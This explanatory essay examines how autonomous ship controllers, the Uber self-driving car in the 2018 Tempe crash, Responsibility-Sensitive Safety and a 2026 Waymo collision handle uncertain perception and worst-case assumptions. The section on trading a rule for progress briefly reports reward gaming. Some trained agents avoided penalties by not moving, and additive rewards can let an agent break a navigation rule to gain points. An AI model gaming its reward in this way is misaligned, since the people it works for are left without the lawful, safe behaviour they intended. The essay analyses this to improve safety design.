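The bearing factor is deliberately asymmetric. It is 1 for a ship 45° to starboard but only 0.44 for one 45° to port. The agent can therefore lower its index by keeping the other ship on its port side, which is how two ships should pass when they meet head-on. The team added the direction of approach after finding that the index needed something to deter the agent from crossing ahead of other ships. Passing behind a ship lowers the score because the ship is then moving away.

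The team took the initial weights from the literature, then adjusted them until the agent behaved as desired. An index of 0.3 therefore does not mean that 3 in 10 such encounters end in a collision. Testers cannot check the index's calibration, and a designer cannot compare it with the threshold c/(c + L), which applies only to probabilities.

### The reward and the test results

As long as the agent doesn't collide, its reward at each step is

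λ × (path reward) + (1 − λ) × (avoidance penalty) + (time penalty),

where λ sets the balance between progress and avoidance. The path reward is highest when the ship moves fast along the path and stays close to it. The avoidance penalty has a part for land, which grows as the rangefinder distances shrink and counts obstacles ahead more heavily, and a part for ships, which is ten times the sum of their risk indices. The time penalty is a small constant that discourages dawdling. In a collision, a fixed penalty replaces all of these terms.

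No term refers directly to a rule, so the agent follows Rules 14 to 16 (head-on meetings, crossings and the duty to give way) only when this lowers the index. The design does not cover Rule 17, which requires a stand-on vessel to hold its course at first. The index penalises the agent for being near another ship, regardless of which one has to give way.

The agent trained among circular islands and ships that moved in straight lines. After about 4,000 episodes, its collision rate fell to nearly zero. Larsen and colleagues then ran 100 trials each of a head-on meeting, a crossing from starboard and a crossing from port, varying the other ship's angles by up to 5°. The agent behaved correctly in every trial. If the true failure rate in one type of encounter were 3%, 100 successes in 100 trials would still occur about once in 20 attempts, so the result does not rule out failures at nearly that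 rate, even with perfect sensors.

The team also tested the agent in simulations of three stretches of Norwegian water, using recorded ship traffic and real terrain. One was a busy fjord entrance and another was an archipelago with hundreds of islets. The agent found its way through the examples shown, but the paper gives no success rates for these harder scenarios, and the team did not expect the agent to always follow the rules there.

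### Why a risk score does not express doubt

*Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) reprints Rule 7(a) in an appendix, including its sentence on doubt, but no part of the agent's reward implements that sentence. The agent steers a simulated 320-metre tanker by moving the rudder 5° left or right or leaving it where it is. The propeller runs at a constant rate, so the agent cannot slow down to gain time, which Rule 8(e) requires when necessary.

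The agent receives the position, course and speed of every other ship. Waltz and Okhrin assume these data are available from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system ships use to broadcast them. They note that real AIS messages can be noisy or late, and they give the network a memory of the two previous observations, three seconds apart, to make it more robust. The memory may help when messages are missing, but they report no test with noisy, late or missing messages.

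Their risk score is the larger of two numbers, one for the present distance and one for the predicted passing distance. The second usually decides while the other ship is still several miles off. Suppose the other ship will pass d metres outside the tanker's safety zone in t seconds, and the tanker is not about to cross its bow. The score is then

0.1^((d + 1.5t) / 3,704).

For a ship that will pass one nautical mile (1,852 metres) outside the zone in ten minutes, the formula gives a score of 0.18. If the one mile is only an average, and the ship is equally likely to pass at the edge of the zone or two miles outside it, the two outcomes score 0.57 and 0.06, which average 0.31. But a controller that puts only its best estimate of one mile into the formula still gets 0.18, as if it had measured the distance perfectly.

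The difference matters because the reward includes a "comfort" term, which penalises any rudder change when no ship scores above 0.2. This term discourages the agent from steering in the uncertain case, where the doubt rule requires the officer to assume that a risk exists. The effect is mild (about 0.05 points per rudder change, and the agent also loses points for the risk itself), but it works against the rule. A better formula for the score would not solve the problem, because the score measures the severity of an encounter, while the doubt rule depends on how well that severity is known.

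The reward handles doubt about the type of encounter similarly, with a separate term that penalises turning left when the other ship is head-on or crossing from starboard. The program classifies a ship as head-on if its bearing is within 5° of the bow and its course is within 5° of the exact reverse of the agent's. A ship counts as crossing from starboard if its bearing is at least 5° to the right of the bow and its course is at least 5° past the reverse.

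Suppose the agent is heading north, on a collision course with a ship of equal speed that is 4° to the right of its bow and on a course of 188°. The program places the ship in no category, because its course is too far from the exact reverse (8°) to count as head-on and its bearing is too small (under 5°) to count as crossing. The left-turn penalty therefore does not apply. The general risk penalty still pushes the agent to avoid the ship, but not to any particular side. An officer in doubt would have to assume a head-on situation under Rule 14(c) and turn right.

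The agent also treats missing data as a sign of safety. Its network needs at least one other ship as input, so when there is none, the program inserts an artificial ship with a risk of zero. The agent would therefore get the same input from a failed receiver as from an empty sea, whereas an officer whose receiver failed would have good reason for doubt.

Given exact data, the agent nevertheless avoided collisions in 24 encounters with a single ship and in 22 standard test problems with up to three ships. An older method, which steers a ship as if obstacles repelled it, collided in some of the standard problems. In the first six single-ship encounters, the other vessel approached from port and should have given way, but the agent turned to keep clear. All the ships in its training had moved in straight lines and never yielded. Rule 17 permits such a turn once the other ship is evidently failing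 to act, but the reward has no term that distinguishes a justified turn from a premature one.

Waltz and Okhrin also ran scenarios in which four and eight ships all converged on one point, and again no ships collided. This test was harder because the other ships turned too. But the same trained network steered every ship, so their maneuvers were compatible, which is not guaranteed when an agent meets ships steered by human crews.

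### Detections from a camera

The simulator in *Aeolus Ocean* (Vekinis and Perantonis, 2023) comes closer to the conditions that cause uncertainty because it includes a camera as well as waves, wind, fog, rain, snow and darkness. Vekinis and Perantonis trained agents to drive an eight-metre motorboat in it. Simulated sonar detects land within 150 metres, and simulated radar detects vessels within 500 metres. YOLOX-S, a neural network that finds objects in images, also searches the camera picture for vessels.

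The detector performed poorly in the dark and blurry scenes. In some of them it found vessels only sporadically, so the system had to fall back on the radar. The simulated radar sends out mathematical rays that fog and darkness do not weaken.

The agent does not receive most of the camera's uncertainty. When the detector finds a vessel, the program sends a ray through the centre of the detection and reads the exact position of whatever it hits from the simulator. It also takes velocities directly from the simulator. The program uses a confidence threshold of 0.5 for detections, which for a well-calibrated detector would be the right cut-off only if a missed vessel and a false alarm were equally serious. The agent does not receive the confidence itself, so it cannot learn to slow down for a detection at 45%.

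Vekinis and Perantonis ran an overtaking, a head-on and a crossing encounter 100 times each, and the agents handled every run correctly. They evaluated the detector separately, on recorded video. They left to later work the question of how far bad weather and poor visibility affect the agents' compliance with the rules. Camera and control are therefore linked in the simulator, but the effect of that link on safety has not been measured.

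### Trading a rule for progress

The reward is a sum of terms, so an agent can make up for a loss in one term with a gain in another. With the weights Waltz and Okhrin chose, each three-second step spent turning left in a head-on meeting subtracts 0.325 points, and each step on a heading 60° away from the destination subtracts 0.108 points. One minute of turning left therefore loses as many points as three minutes on that heading. If the lawful right turn takes the tanker off course for longer than that, and both turns keep it clear of the other ship, turning left earns a higher reward. The agent did turn right for the head-on ships in the tests, but the reward does not guarantee that it always will.

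Vekinis and Perantonis concede a more dangerous version of the problem. In rare cases, their agent might be penalized more for temporarily moving away from its destination than for failing to avoid another vessel. They suggest further calibration or, preferably, replacing the single network with several smaller ones, so that a collision-avoidance network feeds its output into the navigation network.

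Raising the penalties is the obvious remedy, but it can produce false alarms. Early in training, some of the motorboats avoided penalties by not moving. Designers discourage this by penalising delay or stopping, which has its own side effects.

The reward used by Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, is an example. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, a collision costs 50, and coming to a stop costs 40 and ends the episode. Suppose an agent can only stop or carry on, and carrying on leads to a collision with probability p and otherwise to the destination. Counting only these final amounts, carrying on is worth 50(1 − p) − 50p, or 50 − 100p. Stopping is better only if

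−40 > 50 − 100p,

which means p > 0.9. The agent should therefore accept a collision risk of up to 90% before it stops. An agent normally has other options, such as turning, and the stopping penalty served to end unproductive episodes, not to express a view on safety. But the numbers still imply a threshold for responding to danger, and it is far from "any doubt".

To test whether adding the rules to the reward is enough, the same study compared three kinds of agents: one with no reward for following the rules, one with such a reward taken from earlier research, and one that could choose only actions verified as lawful. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for three million steps on encounters designed to be critical. After training, the agents that had the rules only in their reward still frequently broke them and collided, while the restricted agents always complied with the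 formalised rules and never collided. This is direct evidence against relying on the reward alone, although the study tested only one such reward design, and a better-tuned one might have done better.

### Allowing only lawful actions

Krasowski and Althoff wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. For example, whenever the agent's ship is the stand-on vessel, it must not turn until that role ends. At each step the program determines which rule applies and removes every action that would break it, a technique called action masking. The agent normally chooses among combinations of seven accelerations and seven turning rates. As the stand-on vessel, it can only keep its course and speed. As the give-way vessel, it must turn by at least 20°, and the program searches for manoeuvres that end the risk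 of collision. The reward affects only the choice among the remaining actions, so the agent cannot break a rule to make progress.

When the program searches for an ordinary give-way manoeuvre, it assumes that the other ship will hold its course and speed, and adds a margin around that ship. To detect an emergency, it calculates every position the other ship could reach within three minutes, given limits on its speed and acceleration. If any of these positions overlaps with the agent's projected track, an emergency manoeuvre replaces the normal choice.

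At the acceleration limit in the study, 0.045 m/s², a ship could be up to

½ × 0.045 × 180² ≈ 730 metres

from where it would have been on a steady course. The program asks only whether contact is possible, however unlikely, which makes this check the nearest equivalent to the doubt rule in any of the four controllers. The set of possible positions grows quickly with time, so a check that looked much further ahead would find an emergency in many harmless encounters.

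This default covers only uncertainty about what the other ship will do next. Krasowski and Althoff assume that the agent observes the other ship's current position and motion without error. Their method could probably allow for a bounded measurement error by starting the prediction from a region instead of a point, but this would cause more false emergencies. The method would not help with a vessel that the sensors had missed, because it would have no starting position for the prediction.

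The proof is also limited to two power-driven ships on the open sea, because the COLREGs can impose conflicting requirements when there are more ships. The regulations do not define how to minimise risk in an emergency, so the researchers designed their own emergency manoeuvre, which they could not formally verify. They therefore proved compliance with the formalised rules, but showed the absence of collisions only in tests.

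None of the four teams reports testing its learned controller on real water. Krasowski and Althoff cite real-world experiments by Kufoalor and colleagues with two other vessels, but those experiments used model predictive control, which repeatedly computes the best manoeuvre from a model of the ship instead of learning by trial and error. Waltz and Okhrin planned experiments with miniature vessels. They also listed dangers their agent could not detect, including shallow water, fixed obstacles and any vessel without AIS.

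## The 2018 Uber crash, in which uncertain classification delayed braking

The ship controllers trained by reinforcement learning encountered uncertain objects only in simulation, but Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) was testing self-driving cars on public roads. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of them, a modified Volvo XC90 driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel, hit a 49-year-old woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

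The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, published the fullest account of the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators built the report's timeline from the car's own data.

### From first detection to impact

The car carried radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or, if unknown, "other". The first label below came from the radar and the rest from the lidar.

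| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary; not in the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
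| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
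| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new label | No new prediction | Operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the last second because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not because it was reacting to the woman. The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to pass the object on its right. That would have been sensible for a stationary object, but the pedestrian was walking from left to right, so the plan would have steered the car into her path.

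### How a new label erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to drive along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new. By 2.6 seconds before impact, the sensors had been following the woman for three seconds as she walked from the turn lanes into the left through lane, but the software labeled her a bicycle and predicted that it would stay still.

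Doubt about what an object is does not make its past positions less certain. A lidar can measure that an object has moved two metres to the right even when it is unclear whether the object is a bicycle or a person. ATG's design nevertheless made the system's knowledge of an object's past positions depend on how it classified the object.

The software handled "other" objects worse. It assigned them no goal, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The car was therefore least cautious about the objects whose classification was most uncertain, which is the reverse of a conservative default.

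Lost tracking history may not explain the whole failure. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the same label long enough to use some history, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the lane. It had at most 0.3 seconds of history to weigh against the goal associated with the label. A longer record of her sideways movement might have outweighed that goal, but this can't be determined from the logs.

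Even a correct label would not have fully solved the problem, because the software never assigned pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing. It could still predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

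### Why the car waited before braking

ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. ATG called this action suppression. The software did not alert the operator when that second began.

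If the danger remained, the car braked as hard as the two braking limits allowed, provided that was enough to avoid the collision. If it wasn't, the car sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

ATG attributed the delay to its concern that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. According to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the board's first report on the crash, Uber likewise said that it had disabled emergency braking under computer control to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour.

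This reasoning has some merit, because a short wait gives many of the phantom objects that Taş and Stiller describe time to fade, which avoids needless hard stops and the rear-end collisions they can cause. Between September 2016 and March 2018, ATG recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The published figures don't show how many of these followed needless braking. The board accepted that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, where designers expect errors.

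The argument is much weaker for what happened after the delay. By then the software had spent a second checking the hazard and still predicted a collision, so a false alarm was less likely. Yet the car braked hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay, which made it more likely that braking could no longer prevent a real collision and that the car would therefore not brake hard.

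ATG relied on the operator to cover this gap. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. The NTSB objected to the combination. The design depended heavily on the operator's attention because it delayed braking, was not designed to soften an unavoidable impact, and replaced a working emergency brake.

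### A counterfactual rule for unclassified objects

Suppose the software had treated any unclassified moving object as a road user about to cross the car's path. The following table is a counterfactual calculation, not a finding of the board. Two of its distances come from the board's report, 107 metres at 5.6 seconds before impact and 74 metres at 3.9 seconds. The others are estimates based on the logged speeds. The steady deceleration needed to stop before the point of impact is v²/(2d), where v is the speed in metres per second and d is the remaining distance in metres.

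| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 99 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 3.9 | 74 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.6 | 49 m | 4.1 m/s² |
| 1.5 | 28 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² |

The lidar first detected an unknown object 5.2 seconds before impact. Braking then at 2 m/s², roughly what a driver uses for a red light, would have stopped the car in time. Even under ATG's limits, which required the braking to build up over 1.4 seconds, the car needed only about 42 metres to stop, so it could have started braking as late as about 2.2 seconds before impact. The software did not detect an emergency until a second later.

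The rule works only if the software has detected that the object is moving. At 5.2 seconds the lidar could not determine the woman's speed because it treated her as a new object, although the radar had estimated her speed 0.4 seconds earlier. The software could have applied the rule immediately if it had kept the radar's estimate, but otherwise it would have had to wait for more lidar readings. After later label changes, the software took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to produce a moving path, and a delay that short would have made little difference here.

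A rule for unclassified objects must also cover objects whose labels keep changing. The label changed from "other" to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact, so a rule covering only "other" objects would have released the brakes after one second. The car would have lost about 4 mph and reached the pedestrian's path roughly half a second later, which might not have given her enough time to get clear.

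A rule this broad would cause false alarms, because the car would slow for every vehicle in the next lane whose label changed. About 16,800 vehicles a day used this side of the road, while the city counted 66 pedestrians there in one day. The number of false alarms would depend on how often ATG's labels changed, and no figure for that has been published. Keeping the tracking history would reduce the problem, since a car following its lane moves in a different direction from a person walking across it. The response at 5.2 seconds could also have been gentle and easy to cancel.

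Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved much less. The collision was unavoidable within ATG's limits 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car would only have sounded its alert and begun to slow gently a second sooner. If ATG had also let the car brake to soften an impact, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because braking could build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that ATG adopted later, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s.

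Volvo simulated the emergency brake that ATG had switched off, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The brake came on 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real brake might have done worse.

### The operator and the company

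The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance lasted from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond.

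The board also found that ATG's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. The company had poor procedures for assessing risk, rarely checked the videos of its operators, and had no effective measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a system that seldom fails. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two people to one. ATG was therefore relying on one distractible person to catch hazards the software missed, while tuning the software to avoid false alarms. The other contributing factors the board cited were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

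These findings are separate from the question of legal responsibility. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) reports that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled a civil case with the woman's family.

### What changed afterwards

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. ATG shortened action suppression in stages, then removed it. ATG also let the car brake hard even when this could only reduce the severity of an impact, and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³. Volvo's emergency brake stayed on, two people rode in each car, and a camera monitored the driver's attention.

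The company reported no increase in false alarms from these changes. That is weak evidence about the original conditions, because a slower car has more time to resolve a doubtful detection before it must brake. Under full braking, a car stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 28 metres from 44.6 mph.

ATG also replayed the crash data through the new software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. But the new version also contained other improvements and classified her correctly, so the replay did not test how the software would have behaved if its classification had remained uncertain.

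Some developers now track moving objects without needing to identify them first. Aurora, the self-driving company that later acquired ATG, assigns a generic object label to sensor data it cannot otherwise explain. It predicts the paths of the generic objects that move, and designs its vehicles to approach unknown objects cautiously. Aurora's *Seeing with Superhuman Clarity* describes a separate perception layer for this, called the "Remainder Explainer". These are the company's descriptions of its own product and do not establish an industry-wide standard.

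*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cites the Tempe crash as one example of why systems should detect inputs unlike their training data and fall back on a conservative response. ATG's software already had a simpler warning sign, because its label for the pedestrian kept changing.

Developers have also adopted safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. Aurora uses one to decide whether its vehicles may operate on public roads, according to its *Driverless Safety Report* (2025). The board had recommended that ATG adopt a broader, complete system for managing safety across the company. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists that recommendation as closed in April 2024.

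## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and road users hidden from view

Uber's software in Tempe kept predicting that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's way, and no rule made the car prepare in case she didn't. Designers can instead set in advance the worst behaviour a car must expect from other road users, whatever its software predicts. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of such assumptions, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which has a commercial interest in an agreed definition of when a self-driving car is not to blame.

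Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is based on the observation that no car can guarantee its own safety. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot stop all of them from hitting it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying off the road. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. This standard comes from the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others. RSS turns it into five rules: a car must not hit someone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must treat right of way as something others give it, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

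Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a mathematical model because its creators thought test driving alone would take too long to show that a car is safe. They estimated that human driving causes roughly one fatal accident per million hours, and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

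### The minimum following distance

The first rule becomes a formula for the gap to the car in front. The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as the model allows for, while the rear car accelerates until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The gap is safe if the two cars still do not touch. The smallest such gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative.

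| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (45 mph) |
| u | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Lowest braking rate of the rear car after that | 5 m/s² |
| B | Highest braking rate expected of the front car | 8 m/s² |

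With these illustrative values, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it responds. It then needs another 44.1 metres to stop, for a total of 54.35 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 29.35 metres, or about a second and a half of driving.

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car may accelerate at up to a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. A car that starts with a safe gap and always responds this way cannot hit the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. Similar formulas cover sideways distance and oncoming traffic. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so a car may drive alongside another in the next lane.

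*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof of the lengthwise part, made with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but someone still has to choose values for a, b, B and ρ.

### How hard might the car in front brake?

The rear car cannot measure how hard the other car can brake, so B is a guess about the worst case. The next table varies B and keeps the other values fixed. The last column assumes that every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

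| Highest braking rate expected of the front car | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21 m | 2,770 |
| 8 m/s² | 29 m | 2,100 |
| 10 m/s² | 34 m | 1,830 |
| Unlimited | 54 m | 1,210 |

With no limit on B, the rear car must treat every car in front as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. But if B is set too low, crashes can happen. If a car keeps a gap of 21 metres and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6, the rear car can hit it at about 20 mph, but only if the rear car also accelerates before responding and then brakes no harder than 5 m/s². Pessimism about one value can therefore partly make up for optimism about another.

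The Mobileye researchers want regulators to set the values, because these values determine what every driver may assume about others. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) supports their basic argument that avoiding every crash others could cause is neither possible nor sensible. It also describes related work by Althoff and colleagues, who calculate everywhere other road users could go but leave out behaviour for which those road users alone would be responsible.

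In 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions behind safety models for automated driving. For a range of driving situations, it sets out the assumptions a developer must make about other road users, such as how fast they may go, how hard they may brake and how long they take to respond, but it does not set the values. One company could therefore assume braking of 6 m/s² and another 10 m/s², and both could comply while their cars kept gaps of 21 and 34 metres respectively at the same speed.

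### What a car may assume about hidden road users

RSS has separate parameter values and priority rules for pedestrians. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must be cautious around them. On a road where cars have priority, a car may assume that a person on the pavement will stay there. If the person steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake, regardless of who has priority. Under this rule, the Uber car would have had to brake for the woman in Tempe, provided it had tracked her movement correctly.

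The most cautious assumption is that every hidden spot contains a road user moving at the worst possible speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because a car waiting at a blind junction could never pull out, since an unseen car might always be approaching fast enough to make that dangerous. They therefore let a car ignore hidden dangers that would be "unreasonable", such as traffic moving faster than a set speed or situations that could arise only if someone had already broken the rules. The set speed can depend on the place and on who has priority.

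The exception also applies to children. The 2017 paper includes the example of a child hidden behind a parked car, and the Mobileye researchers allow the approaching car to assume that a hidden pedestrian will not jump into the road. They prove that no collisions can occur, even with hidden road users, if everyone follows the rules, but children often don't. The proof also treats whatever blocks the view as another road user who obeys the rules, so it does not directly cover walls or hedges.

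The exception depends on who would be at fault, whereas the threshold c/(c + L) depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm it would do. A child who runs out between cars outside a school may be breaking a traffic rule, but a driver can easily foresee that this might happen. Because the limits in RSS can vary by place, a regulator could withdraw the exception near schools without changing the rest of the model.

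### Imagined road users

A related method places an imagined road user at the edge of every hidden area and calculates where it could go over the next few seconds. The car must plan a path that avoids all those positions, or be able to stop before reaching them. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) calls these imagined road users "phantom" objects. Elsewhere the word refers to false detections, but here the software adds the objects on purpose. The paper also describes planners that weigh the uncertainty about what is hidden. These planners can drive less cautiously but offer no safety guarantee.

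*Limited Visibility and Uncertainty Aware Motion Planning for Automated Driving* (Taş and Stiller, 2018), an early example of worst-case planning, presents a planner designed to avoid a collision even if the scene develops in the worst way. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) compares a planner with and without this kind of caution at a simulated junction where a vehicle approaches out of sight. The cautious car braked in advance and waited until it could see that the way was clear. The other car kept its speed, saw the vehicle late and braked harder. It still avoided a collision, but by 0.2 metres, a smaller margin than the cautious car had.

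*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies a similar idea to a hill crest that may hide a stationary vehicle. The car must always be able to fall back on full braking after one 0.2-second planning cycle. In simulation, the planner slowed the car before the crest, so its safety filter did not have to intervene.

### The highest speed for a given view

Suppose a car can see D metres of clear road, reacts after ρ seconds at constant speed, and then brakes at b. To stop within the visible distance, it must satisfy

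vρ + v² / (2b) ≤ D.

Multiplying by 2b gives v² + 2bρv − 2bD ≤ 0, and solving for v gives a highest speed of

v = √(b²ρ² + 2bD) − bρ.

If the car can see 10 metres ahead, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², it can stop within that distance from at most 9.3 m/s, or 21 mph. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the limit drops to 12 mph.

This formula is enough for a stationary object beyond a crest, but a child beside the road can enter a stretch that looked clear. Suppose she comes out from behind a parked car that is y metres to the side of the approaching car's path, and runs at speed w. She reaches the path after y/w seconds. If the car is closer than vy/w metres when she appears, its front passes before she gets there. If it is farther away, it must be able to stop. Both cases are covered if

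vρ + v² / (2b) ≤ vy / w,

which gives

v ≤ 2b(y/w − ρ).

The table uses a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s².

| Sideways gap | Highest speed if the child walks fast (2 m/s) | Highest speed if the child runs (3 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 9 mph | No safe speed |
| 2 m | 18 mph | 6 mph |
| 3 m | 36 mph | 18 mph |

A car that always allowed for a running child could not drive down a narrow street lined with parked cars, but one that allowed only for walking children could hit a child who ran. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) derives a more detailed speed limit of this kind and likewise finds it can be far below the official one. Keeping farther to the side reduces the problem, so the limit matters most where the road is too narrow to do so.

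A car that cannot meet the strict limit still reduces the harm by slowing down, because it will hit a child at a lower speed or give her more time to get across. Between the two extremes, the designer has to weigh the delay against the likely injuries on each street.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that she came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that it braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. She had minor injuries.

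The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote in its *ODI Resume* (2026) that the girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. In its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the NTSB drew on video and instead described five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between it and the SUV stopped in front of it. Drivers should expect children to get out of vehicles queuing outside a school at drop-off time.

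This calculation illustrates the formulas and is not a reconstruction of the crash. In its account, Waymo does not say how far away the girl was when she came into view or how hard the car braked. The table shows the distance needed to stop from 17 mph (7.6 m/s).

| Reaction time | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 7.3 m | 5.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 9.6 m | 7.4 m |
| 1.0 s | 13.4 m | 11.2 m |
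| 1.5 s | 17.2 m | 15.0 m |

A car still moving at 6 mph needs another 0.45 metres to stop at the higher braking rate, or 0.72 metres at the lower one. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so under constant braking, a car that started at 15.9 mph (√(17² − 6²)) or less, instead of 17 mph, would have stopped before the point of contact. This holds for any braking rate and reaction time, but it assumes that the girl appeared at the same distance. In reality, a slower car would have arrived later, and she would have been somewhere else by then.

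The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 12 metres to the south, according to the NTSB. The car was heading north.

Waymo says its peer-reviewed model shows that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If the human also started at 17 mph and braked as hard as the car, they would have begun braking 0.26 seconds later than the car at a deceleration of 8 m/s², or 0.42 seconds later at 5 m/s². That delay is plausible. But the comparison covers only reactions after the girl appeared. A careful human who knew the school might have been driving more slowly, and then would not have needed to react faster than the car.

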